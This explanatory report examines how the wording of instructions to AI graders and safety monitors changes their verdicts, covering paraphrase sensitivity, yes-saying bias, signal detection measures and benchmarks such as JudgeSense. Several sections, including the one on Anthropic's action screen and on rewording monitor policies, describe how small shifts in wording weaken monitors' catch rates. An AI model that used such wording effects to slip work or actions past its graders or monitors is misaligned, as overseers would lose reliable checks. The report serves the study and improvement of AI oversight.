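# Framing effects in the instructions given to AI graders and monitors

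## How AI graders and monitors are instructed, and what a framing effect is

AI developers now use AI models to judge the work of other AI models, because human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume. One model answers an exam question, patches a program or carries out a long task on a company's servers, and another reads the result and returns a verdict. An *evaluator* is any AI model that returns such a verdict. A *grader* is an evaluator that scores or compares work; research papers often call it a judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A *monitor* is an evaluator that reads a system's actions or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on how such evaluators fail, still calls them the only scalable way to assess work whose quality depends on its meaning.

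An evaluator's *instruction* is all the text that tells it what to decide and how, excluding the work being judged. The evaluator usually has only this text to go on, whereas a human examiner can ask a colleague what an unclear marking scheme means. A *framing effect* is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by how the instruction presents the task, when nothing relevant to the correct verdict has changed. For example, a grader might tend to pass faulty proofs when told "Confirm that this proof holds" but fail the same proofs when told "Find the error in this proof".

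### The parts of a grading call

A grading call is a single request to a grader. For example, a call might ask the grader to assess a coding agent's patch for a program that crashes on empty files. The wording below is invented but ordinary.

| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Role line | "You are a senior engineer reviewing code." |
| Question | "How well does the patch fix the reported bug?" |
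| Rubric | "5: fixes the bug and breaks nothing. 3: fixes the bug in common cases. 1: does not fix it." |
| Background notes | "An internal agent wrote this patch. The release ships tonight." |
| The work | The bug report and the patch |
| Presented reasoning | The agent's own account of why the patch works |
| Output format | "Explain briefly, then give a score from 1 to 5." |

The question defines what the grader must decide, and the rubric lists the criteria and describes the score levels. Those descriptions define much of the standard. If the description of a 3 were changed to "fixes the bug in most cases that matter", the same patch might earn a different score, and it would be hard to tell whether the standard had changed or only its wording.

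Some background notes bear on the quality of a patch, such as a note that the program must also run on an old operating system. Others don't but may still change the score, such as a note that the release ships tonight. Presented reasoning is hard to classify because the judged system wrote it, but the person who builds the call chose to include it. It can help a grader follow a difficult patch, but it is also the part of the call where the judged system argues for its own work.

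Evaluation prompts in practice often differ in their rubrics, examples, context and formatting all at once, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. So when two companies' graders disagree, the disagreement alone cannot show which part of the prompt is responsible. To find out, experimenters change one part and hold the rest fixed.

### Scores, comparisons and flags

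In pointwise grading, the evaluator sees one piece of work and gives it a score or a pass. Wahi ran a pointwise grader that read a codebase and rated it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Its ratings differed from reference ratings for 54 codebases by an average of 0.96 points (the mean absolute error). Senior engineers supplied only 15 of the reference ratings. A second model, which Wahi had tuned to agree with the engineers, supplied the other 39, so this error largely measures disagreement between two models.

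In pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. It no longer has to decide what a score of 4 means, and a generous tone in the instruction should raise its judgment of both answers about equally and so cancel out. But the answers have to appear in some order, which allows position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

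A monitor reads a record of an agent's actions or reasoning and usually either flags it or lets it through. Many monitors first give the record a suspicion score and flag it only if the score is above some threshold.

A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in two ways. *False acceptance* means passing work that is wrong, or failing to flag conduct that should be flagged. A *false alarm* means rejecting work that is right, or flagging conduct that is acceptable. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. A false alarm on a good patch wastes an engineer's afternoon, while a false acceptance can send a broken program to customers.

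Few people read individual verdicts. Benchmarks average thousands of them into one score for a model. In reinforcement learning, developers can use a grader's scores as the reward, so training strengthens whatever the grader passes, including flawed work it passes by mistake. A monitor's alarm may halt an agent or call in a person. Some verdicts also feed into published figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposed tracking how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Aditya Soni, Reuters, 2026) reported that the company put the share its model Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from around 1% about six months earlier. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that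 tracks AI. The rating models have to rely on the scale's wording to decide whether Claude led a project or only collaborated on it.

### Why a verdict changes

Suppose a grader fails a patch, someone edits the grader's instruction, and the grader then passes the same patch. The edit may not have caused the change, even though it appears to have.

A changed verdict could be due to chance, because language models normally choose each next word with some randomness and can give different verdicts on the identical prompt. Experimenters can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, as Hwang and colleagues did for every model that allowed it. Wahi reran unchanged test suites of 9 to 100 cases and found that the totals typically moved by one case at most, but a steady total can hide individual verdicts that flipped in opposite directions. Testing whether wording affects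 verdicts therefore requires a baseline, the evaluator's *repeat agreement*, which is how often it gives the same verdict when given the identical prompt twice.

Suppose a grader marks 100 answers under two wordings with the same meaning, and 10 verdicts differ, far more than change when the same wording is rerun. If five answers went from fail to pass and five from pass to fail, the grader shows *paraphrase sensitivity*, meaning that its verdicts disagree across wordings, whatever the direction. The pass rate is unchanged, but any single verdict deserves less trust. If nine answers went from fail to pass and one went the other way, the new wording pushes verdicts toward acceptance, which is a framing effect. A framing effect between synonymous wordings is also a case of paraphrase sensitivity, because the verdicts disagree. But framing effects can also come from irrelevant additions, such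 as the note about tonight's release, which are not paraphrases.

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, separate instability from directional bias in the same way and give a measure of the bias. They wrote 300 small arithmetic problems in which two people spend time or money, and asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each problem came in 14 versions, some neutral and some with one of the three comparison words added to the prompt. For each possible answer, they measured how often a model gave it on problems where it was wrong. Adding "equal" raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers from negligible under neutral wording to as much as 94%. The larger models were less affected by "more" than the smaller ones, but more affected by "equal". Neutral prompts also produced directional errors. When the neutral sentence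 came at the start, the rate of wrong "more" answers ranged from 26% for one model to 93% for another. A framing effect therefore has to be measured against the model's answers under neutral wording, not against zero.

These models were doing sums, not grading, and newer ones have since replaced them, but the same measure applies to grading. If the possible answers are "accept" and "reject", the rate of wrong "accept" answers is the false acceptance rate, or the share of bad work that the grader passes. The rate of wrong "reject" answers is the false alarm rate.

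An edit may also change what counts as good work. If a patch fixes a bug but slows the program, a grader can correctly pass it when asked "Does the patch fix the bug?" and fail it when asked "Does the patch fix the bug without slowing the program?" Such a *change of criterion* is often easy to spot, but some cases are unclear. Hwang and colleagues illustrate framing with the questions "Does this seem fine?" and "Does this seem problematic?" A mediocre answer might be neither, so a careful reader could say no to both without contradiction. Their experiments use terms that are closer to exact opposites, such as toxic and non-toxic, and all 14 models they tested still contradicted themselves on some items.

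The idea of a framing effect comes from research on people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody; 72% chose the first. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that go with a choice a "decision frame", and held that a rational preference should not reverse when the frame changes. Survey researchers have long dealt with a related problem called acquiescence, or yes-saying,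 in which some respondents agree with a statement largely regardless of its content, so that "I am a tidy person" and "I am an untidy person" can both get a yes. Hwang and colleagues draw on both lines of research, but their experiments are closer to the work on yes-saying because they negate a question and don't involve gains and losses. Reversals are more serious in grading than in the disease problem, because a patch either fixes the bug or doesn't, so a grader whose verdict changes with the frame has been wrong at least once. The students were at worst inconsistent, since both descriptions of a programme carry the same expected number of deaths and neither programme is the correct answer.

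### Operating point and discrimination

When a new wording makes a grader pass more work, the grader may have become more lenient or worse at telling good work from bad, and the pass rate can't show which.

A hypothetical test set contains 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Under its original instruction, a grader accepts 90 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The table compares this with two possible results of rewording the instruction.

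| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 90 | 20 | 85% | 2.12 |
| Lenient wording | 96 | 35 | 80.5% | 2.14 |
| Damaging wording | 90 | 35 | 77.5% | 1.67 |

The last column is a measure from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise. Suppose the grader forms a numerical impression of how good each answer is and accepts every answer that scores above a cut-off. Right answers score higher on average than wrong ones, but both vary, and their scores form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. *Discrimination* is how well the grader separates good work from bad, wherever the cut-off lies. It is measured by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The *operating point* is the balance between false acceptances and false alarms, which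 depends on the cut-off.

The two acceptance rates are enough to work out d′. Write z(p) for the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Then d′ is z of the acceptance rate for right answers minus z of the acceptance rate for wrong ones:

- original wording: z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12
- lenient wording: z(0.96) − z(0.35) = 1.75 + 0.39 = 2.14
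- damaging wording: z(0.90) − z(0.35) = 1.28 + 0.39 = 1.67

Under the lenient wording the curves are as far apart as before. Only the cut-off has slid down, so false acceptances rise from 20 to 35 while false alarms fall from 10 to 4. A developer who dislikes the new balance can undo it by demanding a higher score for a pass. Under the damaging wording false acceptances rise just as much and false alarms stay at 10. The curves have moved closer together, and no choice of cut-off brings the lost separation back. Accuracy falls in both cases, so a report that gives only accuracy would treat a problem with an easy remedy and a problem without one as more or less the same. (With 100 answers of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of a little over 0.2, so a real test of the drop from 2.1 to 1.7 would need more answers.)

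When a grader returns scores on a scale and not just a pass or fail, AUROC can measure how well it separates good items from bad ones without assuming bell curves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the original and lenient wordings both correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, and the damaging wording to about 0.88.

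A grader's average error can improve even as it loses the ability to tell good code from bad, as happened in Wahi's code-quality project. Wahi had set a second model to rewrite the grader's instruction repeatedly and keep whichever version brought the ratings closest to the reference. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader responded with prose that contained no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every missing value. A grader that gives everything a 3 has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance. The mean absolute error still improved from 0.96 to 0.92, because a flat 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the grader's scattered 4s and 5s had been, so the system selected the placeholder instruction as the best version.

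A monitor's cut-off tends to sit far out in the tail of the curve, because acceptable actions vastly outnumber bad ones. Soni also reported that Anthropic screens every action its agents take before it goes ahead, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Whatever mix of rules and models does the screening, its false alarm rate can hardly be higher than that. On the bell-curve model, a monitor with the original grader's d′ of 2.12 that had to keep its false alarms to one in 47,000 would catch only about 2% of bad actions. The lenient wording in the table moved the grader's cut-off by a little under half a standard deviation. An equal move toward flagging would multiply this monitor's false alarms more than sixfold, to about one in 7,000 acceptable actions, and an equal move toward leniency would leave it catching fewer than one bad action in a hundred.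 These figures illustrate how much a small change in wording could matter that far out in the tail. They don't estimate the performance of Anthropic's screen, because a block rate doesn't show how well the screen separates bad actions from acceptable ones, and the model is shaky so far from the centre.

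## Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning

People who want the same thing from a grader rarely word the instruction the same way. One developer might write "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", while another writes "How coherent is the following text?" and adds the same labeled scale. Both instructions set the same standard, so a summary that earns a 4 under one should earn a 4 under the other.

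In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu (2026) tested 25 graders from eight vendors on pairs of wordings like this one. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. Graders rate the coherence of 250 summaries, judge whether 250 statements are factually correct, pick the more relevant of two passages in 250 items drawn from 50 search topics, and pick the better of two chatbot answers in 130 items drawn from 68 questions. Bellibatlu wrote five wordings for each task and gave the graders each item under two of them. All five wordings for a task ask for the same kind of answer in the same direction, so "yes" never means "correct" in one and "wrong" in another.

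### Subtracting the noise

Bellibatlu measured how often a grader gave an item the same verdict under both wordings. To allow for chance, Bellibatlu also sent each prompt a second time, unaltered, and subtracted repeat agreement:

change in agreement = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

On the coherence task, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave the same rating under both wordings for 79.2% of the summaries. It gave the same rating to identical prompts 99.8% of the time, a difference of 20.6 percentage points. Rewording the question therefore changed about a fifth of Haiku's ratings, and almost none of those changes were due to chance.

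The subtraction works well for a steady grader like this one and badly for a noisy one. Suppose a grader returns verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Two runs under different wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k. Two runs under the same wording agree with probability Σ p_k² or Σ q_k², and repeat agreement is the average of the two. The expected change is therefore

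Σ p_k q_k − ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²) = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Two hypothetical graders judge the same borderline answer. The steady one always passes it under the first wording and always fails it under the second. Its agreement across wordings is 0 and its repeat agreement is 1, so the change is −1, the largest possible drop. The noisy one passes the answer 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. Its usual verdict also reverses, but its agreement across wordings is 0.48 and its repeat agreement is 0.52, so the change is only −0.04.

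One version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash agreed with itself on 62.8% of summaries when the instruction was reworded and on 63.0% when nothing changed. Judged only by that difference of 0.2 percentage points, it would look like a very stable grader, even though it often disagreed with itself when given the same instruction twice. Bellibatlu does not interpret any result where repeat agreement is below 90%, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of grader and task.

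When Bellibatlu ran Haiku inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent, the model's agreement across wordings on coherence fell to 0.560. Its repeat agreement fell by more, to 0.684. The measured loss, which is the gap between the two, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the grader had become less consistent on both measures. A developer whose grader runs inside such a harness can't rely on a figure from direct calls to the model.

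### How much agreement graders lose

By the formula, any difference between the effects of two wordings gives a negative expected change, so a large enough test will always find a loss. The size of that loss is what matters. After the first grader's results were in, Bellibatlu set 0.02 as the smallest loss worth caring about.

| Task | Verdict | Graders with a readable result | Mean loss of agreement | Above 0.02 after clustering by vendor? |
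|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | Not established |

The last column matters because the 25 graders aren't independent evidence. Three of them are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and models with the same training methods probably share the same quirks. Clustering by vendor treats each company's graders as a related group when calculating the uncertainty. Treating the graders as independent would put all four losses past the threshold, but it would overstate the precision by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. With clustering, the preference loss narrowly misses the threshold and the relevance loss falls well short. Both losses may still be real, but this test can't distinguish them from trivial ones.

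Coherence stands out partly because a five-point scale has more boundaries to cross. Most of the disagreements were by a single point. When Bellibatlu reduced the ratings to "4 or 5" against "3 or below", the mean loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. A team that passes everything rated 4 or higher should expect a loss closer to 0.074. The exact ratings carried little information anyway. The best grader matched the human coherence rating 45.2% of the time, and a grader that always answered 4 would have matched it 34.8% of the time. Small losses on two-way choices don't guarantee stability, since a grader can go from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one and still be recorded as consistent.

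Newer graders did somewhat better, but the evidence for this is weak. Among the 16 with readable results on all four tasks, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lost the least on average, and the two newest Qwen models came fourth and fifth. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were near the bottom. But Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least stable of all. Gemini 3.7 Flash also had a repeat agreement of only 0.902 on coherence, so noise may explain part of its good result on that task. Size made no consistent difference within the Qwen3 family. On relevance, the middle model lost 0.004, the smallest 0.032 and the largest 0.036. The graders were mostly small and mid-sized models, and none were from OpenAI.

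These results measure paraphrase sensitivity, not whether a particular wording makes graders more lenient. Each item appeared under only one pair of wordings, and the five wordings can't be compared with each other under this design. No person or model independently checked that the 40 pairs of wordings are equivalent, although they are short and plain enough for a reader to judge.

### What went wrong the first time

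The first version of the benchmark, from April 2026, greatly overstated how often graders changed their factuality verdicts. Eight of its nine graders were recorded as changing them on 37% of the pairs. One of the five wordings asked whether the response contained errors, so "yes" meant "wrong" under that wording and "correct" under the other four. A grader that answered both questions correctly was therefore counted as contradicting itself. With the answers realigned, those eight graders were consistent on every pair, and the ninth was consistent on 88%.

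An automatic check had missed this. Bellibatlu had used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the prompts in each pair were equivalent, and it approved 494 of 500 pairs, including at least 32 that contained the inverted question. Nearly every grader failed at the same rate, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Models from different companies, with different training, are unlikely to share a weakness that exactly, so the problem was probably in the test. These results don't settle whether graders can handle a question that really is about faults.

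The two tasks with paired candidates had the opposite problem. The better candidate always came first, and eight of the nine graders answered "A" every time, which gave them perfect agreement. They may have been right, biased toward the first position, or both. The current version shows each pair in both orders, and the graders choose "A" about half the time. Modest losses, shown in the table, have replaced the perfect scores, and the 37% on factuality has shrunk to a loss of 0.057.

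Bellibatlu also withdrew an intermediate version's conclusion that the choice of task matters more than the choice of grader. Task had seemed to matter more because that version used three graders, all from Anthropic, which behaved similarly. Across 25 graders, task and grader matter about equally.

### Looser rewrites

The wordings in the current *JudgeSense* differ very little. Developers usually rewrite more freely, and freer rewrites reduce agreement more. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took existing grading prompts, had a model write four alternatives to each, and ran all five versions on 12 datasets with five graders. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 with identical prompts. Across wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their breakdown by task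 (their text gives 0.24). It was highest, at 0.69, when graders checked whether an answer followed from a supplied passage, and fell to 0.28 for open-ended ratings of helpfulness and depth.

Ten freelance annotators working from the same rewritten instructions reached about 0.80. The comparison is rough because Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1.

Some of this loss may occur because the rewrites change the criterion. One prompt asks whether a chatbot's response is "understandable", and a rewrite asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", but a dense paragraph can be understandable without being easy. Human raters scored the pairs 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task, which is good but still allows for such differences. The result still matters in practice because a developer who made such an edit would probably consider it harmless.

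The rewrites sometimes changed which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had a grader rank four models under each of the five wordings. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, 43% of rank positions changed between wordings, and two models traded first place. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. Surprisingly, the reading-comprehension questions were among the few where verdicts on individual answers were fairly stable. The four models were probably close in quality, so a few changed verdicts could reorder them.

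Rewording a written policy can also change a monitor's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked models to judge from a record of an agent's actions whether it was safe or unsafe under a safety policy. They rewrote the policy by rearranging sentences, by swapping phrases of equal force ("must not" for "is prohibited from"), or by moving its exceptions to the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope and exceptions. The rewrites still altered up to 9.1% of verdicts after the researchers subtracted the changes that occur on identical reruns, as Bellibatlu does. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four small models tested.

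A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts under the rewrites than under reruns. This is the most encouraging result here for recent models, although it covers only one model and 200 cases. Weng and colleagues report that 31% of the verdicts it did change were on clear-cut cases, but since reruns changed at least as many verdicts, that figure reflects the model's noise and is no reason to suspect the wording. Subasic and colleagues' evidence that newer models are just as sensitive is weaker than it looks, because they compared GPT-5.1's scores with GPT-4o's, which measures whether the two models agree.

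Most prompt revisions change content and wording together. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) varied how detailed the rubric was in a prompt for marking undergraduate psychology essays, whether the prompt described the usual spread of marks, and how the grader should reason toward a mark. They ran the 27 resulting prompts on 153 essays with three models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the detail of the rubric explained 57% of the variation in error between prompts. For GPT-5.4, the reasoning procedure explained the most, at 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasoning procedure explained 32% and the information about marks 24%. These percentages are rough, with only 27 prompts per model, but advice based on one model would have missed what mattered most for another.

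At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error (root mean square) of 5.8 marks. The worst had an error of 10.9, higher than the 7.0 that would have come from giving every essay the average mark. The gap overstates the effect of the prompt, because the best result came from Gemini and the worst from Claude, and because Corsi and colleagues chose the best and worst combinations using the same essays on which they measured the errors. The prompt affected a single essay's mark far less than the essay's quality did. But a prompt that takes two or three marks off every essay has a framing effect in the strict sense, and that effect doesn't average out over a class.

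### Can repeated votes fix it?

If a verdict depends partly on chance, a developer can ask several times and take the majority. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, worked out how many times. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1. The flip rate, the share of verdicts on a question that differed from the majority, averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. On about half the questions, the graders almost always gave the same verdict, while 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56% (possible because ties counted as a third outcome).

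A flip rate understates how often two single runs will disagree. If one verdict in five goes against the majority and there are no ties, two runs differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). However, two features of the design tend to raise the flip rate itself. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, and shuffled their order between trials, so a preference for one position could explain some of the flips. Setting the temperature to zero cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

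A single verdict matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. Using three votes raised agreement to about 90%, and using 11 votes raised it to 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%.

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt template on ten questions, with 20 votes per template. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Chance should account for about one of those, since a 20-vote majority differs from the 50-vote verdict around 3% of the time. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a paraphrase. The test is too small to give a rate, but it shows that voting can't remove the effect of wording, because even 50 votes settle on the verdict that one wording favours, and another wording may favour a different one.

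An alternative is to combine the verdicts from several wordings. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, averaging the scores from five wordings raised the correlation with human scores on three datasets to 0.54 or 0.55, from between 0.42 and 0.49 with the original prompt. Accepting a verdict only when more than half the wordings agreed raised it further, to as high as 0.63. But on tasks with graded scores, 41% of items never reached such a majority, and the items that did were presumably easier, which would inflate the correlation. Subasic and colleagues didn't test five votes under a single wording, so some of the gain may come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording.

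### The artifact objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from crude scoring. A benchmark program might accept only the letter "B" and mark the model wrong when a slightly different prompt leads it to write out the correct option in full. This makes the model look inconsistent. Other programs ignore the written answer and compare only the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

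They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt wordings and scored the answers both with a program and with an AI grader that was given the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 varied across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.28 under the program and 0.005 under the grader. The correlation between rankings of four models under different wordings rose from 0.30 with the program to 0.92 with the grader. On mathematics problems, where the program could recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were already stable and the grader made almost no difference. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the sensitivity to wording disappears once answers are matched correctly, with or without an AI grader.

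The wording still affected some results when people marked the answers. On 27% of the 300 questions they checked, the model was right under some of the 12 wordings and wrong under others. These changes can cancel out in the overall accuracy.

Bellibatlu's reply rests on the difference between solving a task and judging one. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions given to the models being tested but left the grader's own instruction essentially fixed. They showed that a grader can recognise a correct answer in many forms, but not whether its verdict would change if the grading instruction were reworded. A grader also returns a label from a short list, so a program has much less to misread, and better matching would not reverse a change in rating from 4 to 3.

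The objection does apply to one result in *JudgeSense*. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 32.7% of the prompts on one side of the comparison and 12.2% on the other. Unreadable answers count as disagreements, so the apparent loss of 0.158 reflects formatting at least as much as judgment, and Bellibatlu leaves it out of the main comparisons. Two of the relevance wordings were not firm enough about requiring a one-letter reply. The same model also refused about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which came from a medical collection, while Haiku refused none. Counting refusals as unreadable answers would have made the formatting problem look nearly twice as large as it was.

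### When the verdict ought to change

A grader that ignored its instruction would be perfectly stable under rewording. Neither agreement across wordings nor agreement across reruns measures whether the verdicts are correct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 graders and found two that gave the same verdict on reruns at least 95% of the time but favoured answers based on their position. One of them, Qwen3 8B, chose the answer in one position in about 69% of its comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

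*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a more direct reason to distrust stability. In its test, a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the rubric's criterion as its opposite, while the 1,000 medical conversations and answers stayed the same. A grader that read the criterion should have reversed its verdict each time. The grader did so for 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from Meta's LLaMA. Some of the rewritten criteria may not have been true opposites, but such errors would have to be very common to explain figures this low.

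Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, kept the rubrics fixed and altered the answers. On the HealthBench and WildBench benchmarks, scores dropped sharply when statements in an answer were turned into their opposites. Padding an answer with irrelevant text had much less effect, and lowering a score by a quarter often required changing more than 35% of the sentences. The rubric may be as much at fault for this as the grader, since a list of things an answer should contain gives no reason to mark it down for containing anything else.

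In the study by Weng and colleagues, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of the monitors' verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. So the small models whose verdicts changed with synonyms and the placement of exceptions were also following the policy's meaning, and a developer can't fix this inconsistency by choosing a model that is less sensitive to the text.

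## Asking whether a fault is present or absent

A grader checking a chatbot's reply for safety can be asked "Is this text toxic?" or "Is this text non-toxic?" The standard is the same, so a grader that answers yes to one question should answer no to the other. Hwang and colleagues tested 14 graders on pairs like this, which reverse the meaning of "yes". The paraphrases in *JudgeSense* did so only by mistake, in an item that Bellibatlu later withdrew.

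In four tasks, the graders judged whether 1,000 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were truthful, whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical, and whether 300 chatbot replies gave concrete guidance toward a forbidden goal, such as writing a phishing email. The last task is called jailbreak detection, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. Each grader judged every item under both versions of the question (truthful or not truthful, toxic or non-toxic, grammatically correct or incorrect, provided guidance or avoided it). It wrote a one-sentence rationale and then answered yes or no.

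### Counting contradictions

Suppose a grader judges 100 comments under both toxicity questions, with these results.

| "Is it toxic?" | "Is it non-toxic?" | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40 |
| No | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | 14 |
| No | No | 6 |

*Inconsistency* is the share of items that get the same answer to both questions, here 14 + 6 = 20%. *Acquiescence bias* is the share of all answers that are yes, minus one half. The grader said yes 40 + 40 + 14 + 14 = 108 times out of 200, or 54%, so its acquiescence bias is +4 percentage points. If YY is the share of items with yes to both and NN the share with no to both, then

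- inconsistency = YY + NN
- acquiescence bias = ½(YY − NN)

In the second formula, the two kinds of contradiction cancel. Someone who only counted yes answers would see 54% and think the grader was nearly balanced, although it contradicted itself on one comment in five. With ten contradictions of each kind, the share of yes answers would be exactly 50%.

The choice between the two kinds of question still matters because it affects how many comments pass. The grader flags 54 comments when asked "Is it toxic?" and 46 when asked "Is it non-toxic?" This eight-point gap is the framing effect, and it is always twice the acquiescence bias.

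Hwang and colleagues also measured *task-induced bias*. For each grader, they subtracted its overall share of yes answers from its share on one task, then averaged the differences over all graders. A positive value means that graders tend to answer yes more often on that task than they do overall, whichever way the question is put.

### What the 14 graders did

The 14 graders differed widely in how often they contradicted themselves. The table gives six of them, with inconsistency in percent.

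| Grader | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Acquiescence bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.29 | +0.19 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.69 | +2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.51 | −18.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.00 | +2.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.69 | −0.83 |
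| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.77 | −1.38 |

GPT-5-mini was the most consistent. When Hwang and colleagues gave it identical prompts three times, its answers differed on only 0.8% of items, so chance explains little of the 5.69%. LLaMA 3.2 1B is a real, more extreme case of the pattern in the worked example. It gave contradictory answers on about two-thirds of items, yet almost exactly half its answers were yes.

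All four LLaMA models leaned toward yes, all four OpenAI models leaned toward no, and the Qwen models were split. Qwen 2.5 3B often answered no to both questions, but no other grader leaned by more than four points. Even a small lean can account for most of the contradictions in a fairly consistent grader. GPT-5's figures, for example, imply that it answered no to both questions on about 3.7% of items and yes to both on about 1%.

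Averaged over all the graders, inconsistency was about 25% for jailbreaks and truthfulness and about 17% for toxicity and grammar. Those averages mostly reflect the small models. Jailbreak detection stands out more when only the four OpenAI models are counted, with inconsistency of 9.8% against 3.6% for toxicity. Graders gave extra yes answers on grammar and toxicity (task-induced biases of +3.3 and +2.7 points) and extra no answers on truthfulness and jailbreaks (−3.0 points each).

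### The lean toward "no" in newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models. The best evidence on newer ones comes from moral judgments rather than grading. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, up to 105 short stories in six languages. They asked about each story using opposite terms, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" Every model leaned toward "no" in every language. Their measure of this lean is equivalent to acquiescence bias, and it averaged −11 points, compared with −1.38 for GPT-5. So on average, a model was 22 points less likely to condemn an act when the question used the condemning term than when it used the approving one.

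The two figures aren't a fair comparison of old and new models. Many of the stories are morally contested, and the models had to begin their reply with yes or no, whereas Hwang and colleagues' graders wrote a rationale first. Both differences probably enlarge the lean. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), an earlier study of ten models on moral dilemmas, found that a model answered opposite questions consistently when its judgment was firm and inconsistently when it was close to undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off was the most inconsistent, scoring 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. About three-quarters of that inconsistency came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest from a preference for whichever option came last. Switching reasoning on removed most of the inconsistency. The concern is therefore greatest for graders that answer borderline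 cases immediately.

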